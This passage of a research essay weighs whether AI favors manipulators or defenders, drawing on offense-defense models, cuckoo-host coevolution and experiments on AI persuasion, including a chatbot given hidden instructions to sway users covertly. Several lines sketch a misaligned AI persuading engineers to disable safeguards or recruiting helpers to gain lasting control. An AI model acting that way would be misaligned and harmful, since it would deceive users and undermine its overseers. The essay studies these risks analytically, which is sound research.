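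Aggregative success is a reasonable measure for a single company or bank account. But across a whole population, a success rate close to zero can still mean many victims if attempts are cheap enough.

Two simple changes to the software example, neither from Garfinkel and Dafoe, show how much these doubts matter. In the "leaky patches" column, attacks on a patched weakness still succeed a fifth as often as before. The last column has 20 weaknesses instead of 10.

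| Effort by each side | Original example | Leaky patches | Twice as many weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

If patches are imperfect, the attacker's success still falls after its peak, but only to 2, and more effort by the defender doesn't reduce it further. If there are more weaknesses, the peak is higher and comes later. If new weaknesses kept appearing fast enough that there were always twice as many as the defender could find, the attacker's success would keep rising.

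The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so manipulation could follow the pattern without meeting all of them. It could also behave more like missile defense, which Garfinkel and Dafoe give as a counterexample. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If it fires a hundred, ten get through. The defense never reaches saturation because each added missile is another chance for an interceptor to miss, so equal growth always helps the attacker.

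A filter that checks each message separately looks more like missile defense than like fixing software. If it catches 90% of scam messages, ten times as many messages means ten times as many in people's inboxes, even if the filter has the computing power to check them all. Raising the catch rate to 99% would offset that increase. So it matters whether AI gives defenders more checks of the same quality or more accurate ones.

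The case for eventual saturation is strongest where defenders can restrict what people do instead of trying to stop them from being persuaded. A company can't list every lie someone might tell its accountant, but it can list every way money can leave its accounts. If it limits only half of them, a fraudster will ask the accountant to use one of the others, but limiting all of them might bring large losses close to zero. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that tries to persuade someone to switch off a safeguard, provided that the company knows everyone who can do so and the people who must approve it aren't all deceived by the same story.

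### When defending gives attackers more reason to invest

In the software example, the attacker and the defender search separately. Many attackers instead study the defense and look for a way around it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a model of cyberattacks in which AI helps the attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger against any defender (amplification), and it makes the defender's AI less effective (erosion). Erosion only helps against a defender who has AI, so the defender's own investment in AI can make the attacker's next dollar more valuable.

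The chance of a successful breach in this model is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*))

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack. *d* is the defender's investment, and *s* is the breadth of the information the defense can draw on. The effectiveness of the defender's AI, *δ*, falls as the attacker invests more. The "adversarial discount" is the share of that effectiveness the defender loses.

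To see the effect of erosion alone, suppose that *q*₀ is 50% and that the attacker's AI doesn't strengthen the attack at all, so *h* stays at 1. The formula then simplifies to 1/(2 + *δds*). Now let the attacker do some work that halves *δ*:

| AI defense (*δds*) | Chance of a breach before | Chance of a breach after | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Moderate (2) | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
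| Very strong (98) | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

The same work gains the attacker nothing against the undefended target, a lot against the moderately defended one and little against the very strong one. Bono finds that the amount the attacker chooses to invest also rises and then falls as the target's defenses get stronger, at least when erosion is neither very weak nor very strong.

Defending still lowers the moderate defender's chance of a breach from 50% to 33%. But a defender who measures a new tool against last year's attacks will expect 25%. Something similar probably happens with manipulation, since a scammer gains nothing by learning to get past a bank's warning message until the bank starts showing one.

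Under Bono's assumptions, the race settles into a single steady state wherever it starts. If attackers can erode the defense only slightly, they stop using AI against strong defenders, but if they can erode it badly, both sides keep spending heavily. The assumptions exclude defenses that collapse very quickly once attackers start working on them. Bono's results are purely mathematical, so finding out how fast defenses erode in practice would require data.

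Bono's main recommendation is to share information between the places an attacker might strike. Suppose a company divides a fixed capacity to analyze threats among ten such places. If nothing it learns in one place helps in another, the attacker's starting advantage is ten times what it would be against a single place. If half of what the company learns carries over, the advantage is only about 1.8 times the single-place level, and if all of it carries over, having ten places gives the attacker no extra advantage.

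Manipulation seems to offer many opportunities for this. In a romance scam, a dating app may see only the first messages, a messaging service only the next few months of conversation, and a bank only the final payment, which may look like an ordinary transfer. Bono expects companies to share too little information, because most of the benefit goes to others, and to spend too much on private defenses that mainly send attackers to someone else (displacement). Bono bases this conclusion on standard economic reasoning and doesn't derive it from the model.

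### Defenders who don't invest

All of these models have a defender who responds to the threat, but Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies don't respond. They call these companies "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and little interest in fixing either problem. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

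For a company like this, *D* is close to zero. In the software example, the attacker can then use every flaw it finds, and its success grows until there are no more flaws to find. There is no later stage in which investment favors defenders.

Murphy and Stone think the neglect has often been fairly rational. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a company with little worth stealing could reasonably hope they would leave it alone. Cheap AI attacks make that hope less reasonable. Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack, so many may not protect themselves until they have been victims. They also rarely have to pay for the harm to customers whose data they lose, so the amount they think worth spending may be far too little from everyone else's point of view.

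Most households are in a similar position. A retired couple has no security budget and may have unknowingly relied on being too much trouble for a human scammer. So a large bank could be past the peak of the curve while its customers are still on the way up, and displacement would widen the gap.

### Whether the balance ever changes much

History gives some reason to doubt that AI will upset the balance. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok points out that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to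 tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it has taken, and a hacker needs good security too, so a technology that helps either attack or defense affects everyone in both roles.

In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok adds that people often forecast the attacker's progress but forget that defenders will adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but they led to armored cars and bulletproof glass rather than a wave of assassinations. Defenders will adopt any protection that costs less than the loss it prevents, so a forecast based only on new weapons gives an upper limit on the harm.

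Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), which is mainly about whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity. He gives four reasons not to take much comfort from the record:

1. Deaths in war don't measure the balance. A strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War.
2. A temporary advantage may be enough. History has many examples of states that conquered or wiped out others, and it was no help to the losers if the balance later recovered.
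3. An AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. Poisoning the air would be a disaster for people but perhaps not for machines.
4. The worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people in every 100,000 worldwide were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since.

A reader of O'Keefe's post disputed the last reason, suggesting that wars now involve more of the world at once and aren't necessarily more destructive for the countries fighting them. The point about temporary advantages seems the most important for manipulation, because even if investment favors offense only at first and defense later, the early harm can be lasting. A person who loses their life savings during the first phase gets little benefit from better defenses ten years later, and if an AI system gained lasting control through a few well-placed helpers, the second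 phase might never come.

Tabarrok's explanation for the stability also fits manipulation poorly. Inventing a better scam doesn't make a scammer easier to scam, and gives them no reason to develop a defense against it. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Wei Dai raised a related worry that AI systems or groups of people that have permanently fixed their own values could try to manipulate everyone still open to changing their mind, without fear of being manipulated in return. Another commenter noted that speed alone could favor attackers if defense includes a delay that doesn't shrink, such as the time a person needs to respond.

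The argument that defenders adapt is stronger, and it probably holds for banks, governments and large companies. It is weaker for people with little to spend, because the less a defender stands to lose, the less protection is worth buying. Someone with £3,000 in savings can't afford to hire someone to monitor their calls for manipulation, although a bank or phone company might protect millions of such people cheaply if it had a reason to.

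### Whether there is a single balance to measure

Some of this disagreement may come from the concept of an offense-defense balance itself. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes offense-defense theory as a collection of hypotheses. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single definition of the balance is feasible or even desirable. People use the term to mean how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how easily a country can threaten another, or how much trouble defense causes. By the last meaning, having to remember thirty passwords is a sign of attackers' success even if nobody breaks in. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found that AI would probably strengthen some arguments on each side.

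Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that the same AI model can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attackers often have the easier job. They give the example of disinformation, where making convincing fake video takes only widely available tools, while countering it requires many organizations to cooperate.

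An essay from The Course Correct adds that a better defense in one conflict can make another more dangerous. In its fanciful example, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor. Another neighbor has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. Similarly, if banks made transfers very hard to steal, scammers might ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, which are harder to recover.

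Forecasts of the offense-defense balance also have a poor record, as Garfinkel and Dafoe warned in War on the Rocks. Before the First World War, European powers failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders.

These objections seriously weaken any claim that AI favors offense or defense in general. They apply less to the contest success function, which requires specifying the attacker, the defender, what each invests and what counts as success. Banks can specify much of this for payment fraud because they record the attempts they stop and the money they lose. This is harder for persuasion, because opinion change has no obvious unit of measurement and people may not know that someone changed their opinion.

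## Deception and detection in nature

Animals were deceiving each other long before anyone could talk. Their contests are easier to measure than persuasion, since a biologist can count the eggs or chicks that each side loses. Biologists call a signal deceptive if it harms another animal by leading it to act as though something false were true, whether or not the deceiver has intentions.

When two species affect each other's survival, a change in one can favor a change in the other. Biologists call this coevolution. If a bird gets better at spotting foreign eggs, for example, the cuckoos whose eggs are hardest to spot will have the most surviving young.

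### Who has more to lose

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), compared these contests to arms races and asked what might put one side ahead. One answer, the life-dinner principle, comes from a fable by Aesop. The rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A slow rabbit dies and has no more young, while a fox that misses one rabbit can usually catch another and still breed. Natural selection should therefore favor speed more strongly in rabbits, which keeps them ahead if all else is equal.

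All else often isn't equal, as McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, showed with a mathematical model. Most rabbits seldom meet a fox, but every fox has to catch rabbits. Suppose each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, a share *p* of them succeed, and there are *R* prey for each predator. Let *b* measure how sharply hunger raises a predator's risk of death. If both species die of other causes at the same rate, selection is stronger on the prey only when

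*b* < (*ap*)² / *R*

With one attack per unit of time and a 50% success rate, *b* has to be below 0.25 if there are as many predators as prey, and below 0.0025 if there are a hundred prey for each predator. So the life-dinner principle often fails when predators are rare, an opposing effect that biologists call the rare-enemy principle.

Both principles seem relevant to manipulation, but one favors the target and the other favors the manipulator. A pensioner who falls for a scam may lose everything, while a scammer who fails has only wasted a phone call, so the pensioner has more reason to be good at this. But the scammer gets more practice, making calls all day and needing some of them to succeed to earn a living, while the pensioner may face a serious attempt once in ten years. A bank's fraud team has both the motive and the practice, whereas an engineer whom a misaligned AI tries to recruit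 may have no practice at all.

### Cuckoos and reed warblers

The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, which means it gets other birds to raise its young. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the female visits the nest of a small bird such as a reed warbler in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying its clutch. She removes one egg and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, while still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about five weeks.

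Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke tested much of this routine by putting model eggs in reed warblers' nests. The warblers accepted 97% of the models that resembled their own eggs, but rejected odd-looking ones at 69% of nests. They threw out every look-alike that appeared before they started laying. They were more likely to reject a model that arrived at dawn, when they lay their own eggs, than in the afternoon, when they are more often away. They were also more suspicious after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. The cuckoo's mimicry, timing and speed each get around one of these defenses.

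The defenses seem to have evolved because of cuckoos. Birds that cuckoos can't use, such as those that nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs. Cuckoos have evolved eggs that closely match the host's only where hosts reject odd ones. The dunnock, for example, lays plain turquoise eggs and doesn't reject foreign ones, and the cuckoos that use its nests lay pale brown, spotted eggs. Attackers in Bono's model of cyberattacks behave similarly.

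### How strict a host should be

A host that rejects suspicious eggs will sometimes destroy its own. Davies and colleagues estimated what this costs a reed warbler when the cuckoo's egg is a good imitation. A nest normally holds four warbler eggs, or three if a cuckoo has replaced one. A warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo's egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and so loses the whole brood. When it picks the right one, it cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5. If there was no cuckoo egg, it still makes a mistake 30% of the time and throws out an average of 1.2 of its own. The average number of its own eggs that survive is then:

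| | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Warbler accepts every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Warbler rejects | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 |

A warbler that rejects an egg saves 1.75 eggs if there is a cuckoo egg in the nest and loses 0.36 if there isn't. If cuckoos parasitize a share *q* of nests, rejecting is worthwhile when 1.75*q* is greater than 0.36(1 − *q*), or *q* is above about 17%. (Davies rounds 3.64 down to 3.6 and gets 19%.) The rate across Britain is about 6%, so a warbler usually does better to accept a good imitation, even though it will sometimes raise a cuckoo.

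Warblers also adjust to the danger. After seeing the stuffed cuckoo, they rejected 56% of the look-alike eggs. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997, and the share of nests where warblers rejected odd-looking model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. This decline was too fast to be genetic, so individual birds were probably becoming less suspicious as cuckoos became rarer.

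Hosts can also be more or less strict. A host's acceptance threshold is how unusual an egg can look before the host rejects it. Scharf (2020) explains that the best threshold balances the two kinds of mistake, and depends on how often the host meets parasites and what each mistake costs. For example, suppose that missing a cuckoo egg costs four chicks and a false alarm costs one. The last three columns of this invented example give the average number of chicks lost per nest:

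| Host | Cuckoo eggs rejected | False alarms in other nests | Loss at 1% parasitism | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Moderate | 60% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Strict | 80% | 15% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Very strict | 95% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The host that does best accepts every egg when parasites are very rare, is moderately strict when the parasitism rate is 10%, and is strict when it is 30%. A very strict host catches almost every cuckoo egg but never does best, because it destroys too many of its own eggs.

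People who screen their calls face the same trade-off, as do the filters that screen messages for them. If AI leads to more scams, people should be stricter. But if it makes each scam harder to tell from a real message, the same strictness causes more false alarms, and it may be sensible to let more through. Unlike warblers, people can often check, so they can be very strict when a false alarm does little harm. For example, someone who hangs up and calls the bank on the number printed on their card loses only a few minutes if the first call was real.

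### Eggs that work like signatures

Hosts can also make their own eggs harder to copy. In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) compared three warbler species in Zambia. The cuckoo finch, a brood parasite, lays its eggs in the nests of two of them. Spottiswoode and Stevens replaced one egg in each nest with an egg from another nest of the same species, then watched for three days to see whether the owner removed it. They also measured how different the eggs would look to a bird.

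Tawny-flanked prinias rejected 63 of 125 foreign eggs. Their own eggs vary greatly from one female to another, but they rejected a foreign egg only when it looked very different from theirs. Red-faced cisticolas, which rejected 33 of 59, have much less varied eggs but noticed smaller differences. The researchers then simulated cuckoo finches laying in random nests, and predicted that prinias would reject 49% of the real parasites' eggs and cisticolas 52%. Varied eggs and the ability to notice small differences therefore worked about equally well. The third species, the rattling cisticola, has moderately varied eggs and a moderate ability to notice differences. It rejected 23 of 37 eggs, and 211 breeding records from the site contain no case of parasitism, so it may be a former host whose defenses led the parasite to stop using it.

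Variation among hosts' eggs can defeat even an excellent mimic. The eggs of African cuckoos are, on average, almost identical to those of their hosts, fork-tailed drongos. But each female drongo lays eggs with her own colors and markings, and a cuckoo can't match all of them at once. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports that drongos rejected 76 of 114 foreign drongo eggs, most of which the researchers had chosen to be hard to spot. A simulation based on these trials predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of real cuckoo eggs, but only 35.9% if every drongo and every cuckoo laid the average egg of its species. The exact numbers are uncertain because the simulation used just 28 cuckoo eggs, but the difference is large. In six of the trials, a drongo mistakenly threw out one of her own eggs.

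A family that agrees on a secret word for emergencies is doing something similar, because a scammer who can imitate a typical grandson still won't know the word. But the defense is weaker against an attacker who can study each target. A cuckoo can't change her eggs to suit each nest, but an AI persuader with access to a grandson's messages can copy how he writes and what he calls his grandmother, and can use the secret word if it appears there.

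### Why hosts feed a cuckoo chick

Many hosts that reject foreign eggs will feed a cuckoo chick until it is six times their own weight. One explanation, from the biologist Arnon Lotem, is that accepting any chick is safer than learning to recognize one's own. A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch will usually see some of its own, even if a cuckoo has added one. But a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a bird whose first brood was a cuckoo would learn that its young look like cuckoos and reject its own chicks from then on.

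Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that many birds reject foreign eggs in their first breeding season, so they don't seem to depend on this kind of learning. He suggests instead that hosts that are good at rejecting eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so they face little pressure to evolve a second defense, against chicks.

Superb fairy-wrens in Australia fit this account. Cuckoos easily get past their defenses at the egg stage, so the fairy-wrens often end up with cuckoo chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner's *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003) reports that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specializes in fairy-wrens, and 100% of nests with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses them only occasionally. They never abandoned their own broods. According to the University of Cambridge's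 *Cuckoos*, the females notice that the chick is alone and that its calls sound wrong, and they get better at this after raising their own young. If people are similar, a filter that stops nearly every scam could leave its users with little practice at recognizing the rest.

Once reed warblers have accepted a cuckoo chick, it still has to get them to bring enough food. Davies and colleagues put single blackbird and song thrush chicks, each as heavy as a cuckoo chick, in reed warblers' nests, and the parents fed them less than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker played a cuckoo chick's begging calls, which sound like a whole brood, the parents brought as much food as they would for a cuckoo. The warblers can't stop responding to begging, because their own chicks would starve. Likewise, a grandmother who ignored every desperate call from her family would fail a grandson who really needed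 her.

### When a mimic becomes too common

Some predators use deception to catch prey. Male fireflies flash as they fly, and a female of the same species flashes back. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the replies of females of other species and eat the males that come to them. A male that ignored every reply would be safe but would never mate. If fake replies are rare, he does best by taking the risk. If they become common, cautious males should leave more offspring, and the *Photuris* females will catch fewer males. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which the value of a trait depends on how common it is.

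The same process can limit cuckoos. Davies describes a model by Fugo Takasu and colleagues in which no host rejects eggs at first, so cuckoos multiply. Rejection then spreads among the hosts and cuckoos decline, until parasitism is too rare for rejection to do hosts more good than harm. The two populations can reach a balance in which some hosts reject eggs, others accept them, and cuckoos persist. Frequency dependence also protects hosts with unusual eggs, since few parasites can match a rare pattern.

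A scam can likewise stop working because too many people have heard of it, but the scammer can switch to another story. Parasites do something similar, more slowly, when they move to new hosts. As people cleared North America's forests over the past two centuries, the brown-headed cowbird, a brood parasite, spread and met many bird species for the first time. Its new hosts in the forest reject its eggs less than its old hosts in grassland and scrub do, even after allowing for how much damage it does to each. People who meet AI persuaders for the first time may also have weaker defenses, as the forest birds do.

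### How far the comparison with AI goes

These experiments were on birds, so they apply to AI persuaders only by analogy, but they give a reason to doubt that better deception must end in the deceiver's victory. Davies concludes that some of today's contests have probably reached an equilibrium, while in others the hosts are still catching up. Some parasites are doing badly despite superb mimicry. Lund and colleagues estimate that a female African cuckoo at their site produces only about one fledgling every four years. But Dawkins and Krebs list extinction among the ways an arms race can end, and cowbirds contributed to the near-disappearance of Kirtland's warbler in Michigan.

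The comparison is weakest on speed. A cuckoo and its host both evolve over generations, so neither can change completely while the other stays the same. Birds can learn faster than they evolve. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which American robins received a model egg that looked like either a cowbird's or their own, then an ambiguous deep blue one a day later. Robins that had seen the cowbird-like egg rejected the blue one in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for the others. In the paper's model, more learning makes hosts stricter, but it also leads parasites to evolve better imitations.

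People learn far more than robins do and can warn millions of others within a day. But developers can change an AI system within weeks, and the system can change its approach in the middle of a conversation. The kind of equilibrium that a slow contest produces may never form if AI systems change faster than warnings can spread and people can act on them.

Cuckoos are also limited by their need for hosts year after year. If too many hosts reject their eggs, or too few hosts survive, cuckoo numbers fall. A similar limit may apply to fraud gangs, but not to a misaligned AI that needs only one helper.

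## Experiments on how persuasive AI systems are

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, people rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a persuader, then rate it again. A control group chats about something unrelated. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who met the persuader and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the persuader caused a shift of 11 percentage points (pp).

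### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with a wide range of human persuaders. It is the November version of the study whose results Jack Clark called "definitive". Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

In the first three experiments, people recruited online discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a partner. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. Participants could leave after two turns, but a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The human experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

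| Persuader | Background and preparation | Shift against control |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13.9 pp |
| 43 coached debaters | Practice with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | World-championship experience, advance research, about five practice conversations | 8.3 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | Success in a four-round online persuasion contest | 7.2 pp |
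| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, a week to prepare, pay of £140 an hour | 6.9 pp |
| 132 random laypeople | Online recruits | 4.7 pp |

The AI's results varied a little between experiments, so subtracting one row from another gives its lead only roughly. Within the same experiment, it beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the coached debaters by 4.1. The study estimates that no individual human was more persuasive than the AI.

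The setting somewhat favored the AI. Canvassers and debaters normally speak rather than type. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers also blocked copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer. People may also be more persuasive in person, though the study cites earlier research in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive.

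### Why the AI won

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters still closed only about a third of the gap.

The AI normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while an elite debater took 95 seconds to send 54. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers then delayed the AI's replies and limited their length.

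Controlling the length took some care, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the target each day to bring the overall average back to the debaters' level. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already finished, the new target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

The debaters' average for this purpose was 51 words. A model that had averaged 61 words halfway through would get a target of (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words for the second half.

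Under these limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This is evidence against the idea that current AI wins because it understands people in ways that expert persuaders don't. The result is less reassuring in practice, because nobody outside an experiment has to limit an AI to human typing speed.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's extra text persuades mainly because it contains more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

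This is good evidence, but 13 averages can't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together. Two other results support that explanation. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, and slowing the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and useful information about twice as much as its ratings for being enjoyable or understanding. It isn't clear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

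Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people were very bad at telling when a partner was unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one). This is a problem for Mercier's view that people are good at sorting sound information from unsound. He could reply that participants had little reason to check, since being wrong about a policy in a survey had no consequences for them.

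### Donations and lasting effects

Changing an opinion in a survey costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would give away money. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

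In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had registered plans for the main experiments in advance, but not for this follow-up.

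Because 1.9 points of the effect lasted, it is less likely that people were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that persuades voters in January would have little effect left by November unless it contacted them again. Decay matters much less to a scammer, who only needs the effect to last until the victim pays.

### Larger models, extra training and personal data

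*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others, using conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training came with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. Post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.50 points apart.

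The researchers also tried their own post-training. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. *Artificial Influence* had warned of something similar in 2023. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations brought no detectable gain.

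Learning from conversations improved weak persuaders more than strong ones. This makes a runaway improvement in skill somewhat less worrying, but it also means that a group with little money could build a good persuader with no safeguards. The method probably has room to improve, because the researchers let it choose only among replies that followed the same strategy.

The choice of strategy made a larger difference. Telling models to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic questions and listening, did worse than this basic instruction. Emphasizing information also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told another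 model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so lying apparently neither helps nor hurts a persuader much in this setting.

Giving models personal data, such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their view, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. This may be because any chatbot can already respond to what the person tells it.

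The study estimates that a developer who combined the best methods could achieve a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The newer models in the 2026 experiments averaged 13.9 points. The two studies used different issues and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that persuasiveness is rising very fast.

Results also vary with the subject and the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. Opinions of well-known politicians may be harder to change than opinions of policies. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about six minutes of conversation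 moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, and the persuader could start persuading right away. A company that wanted to influence users of its chatbot would have to wait for a suitable moment or risk annoying them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built to resemble ChatGPT.

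Participants used the chatbot normally for four weeks. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

- For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The last group used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

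The researchers also worked out how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. These figures are shares of voters, so they aren't comparable with the shifts in average agreement above. When the study's five-point scale is converted to one from 0 to 100, average agreement shifted by about 1 point in the covert campaign and 12 in the open conversation. The open conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in the other experiments.

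Part of the reason was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still never saw the message. They had chosen basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversations about work and money, and many political subjects would come up less easily.

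Low exposure doesn't explain the whole result. Being in the covert group raised a participant's chance of receiving the message by 51 percentage points. If the message affected only those who received it, its effect on them was the group's average effect divided by that share:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), about five times as large as the effect of the covert conversations. The covert conversations typically included 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument.

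Secrecy itself was less of an obstacle, and hidden persuasion can work when people are already discussing the relevant subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favorably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

Mercier's point that getting an audience is harder than making an argument therefore holds even for a service people use every day. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the models to be more persuasive. A company could use stronger instructions and train its models to persuade, or slant its answers on many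 subjects at once. We can also learn little from the study about scammers, who can begin the conversation and choose the subject.

### Phishing trials

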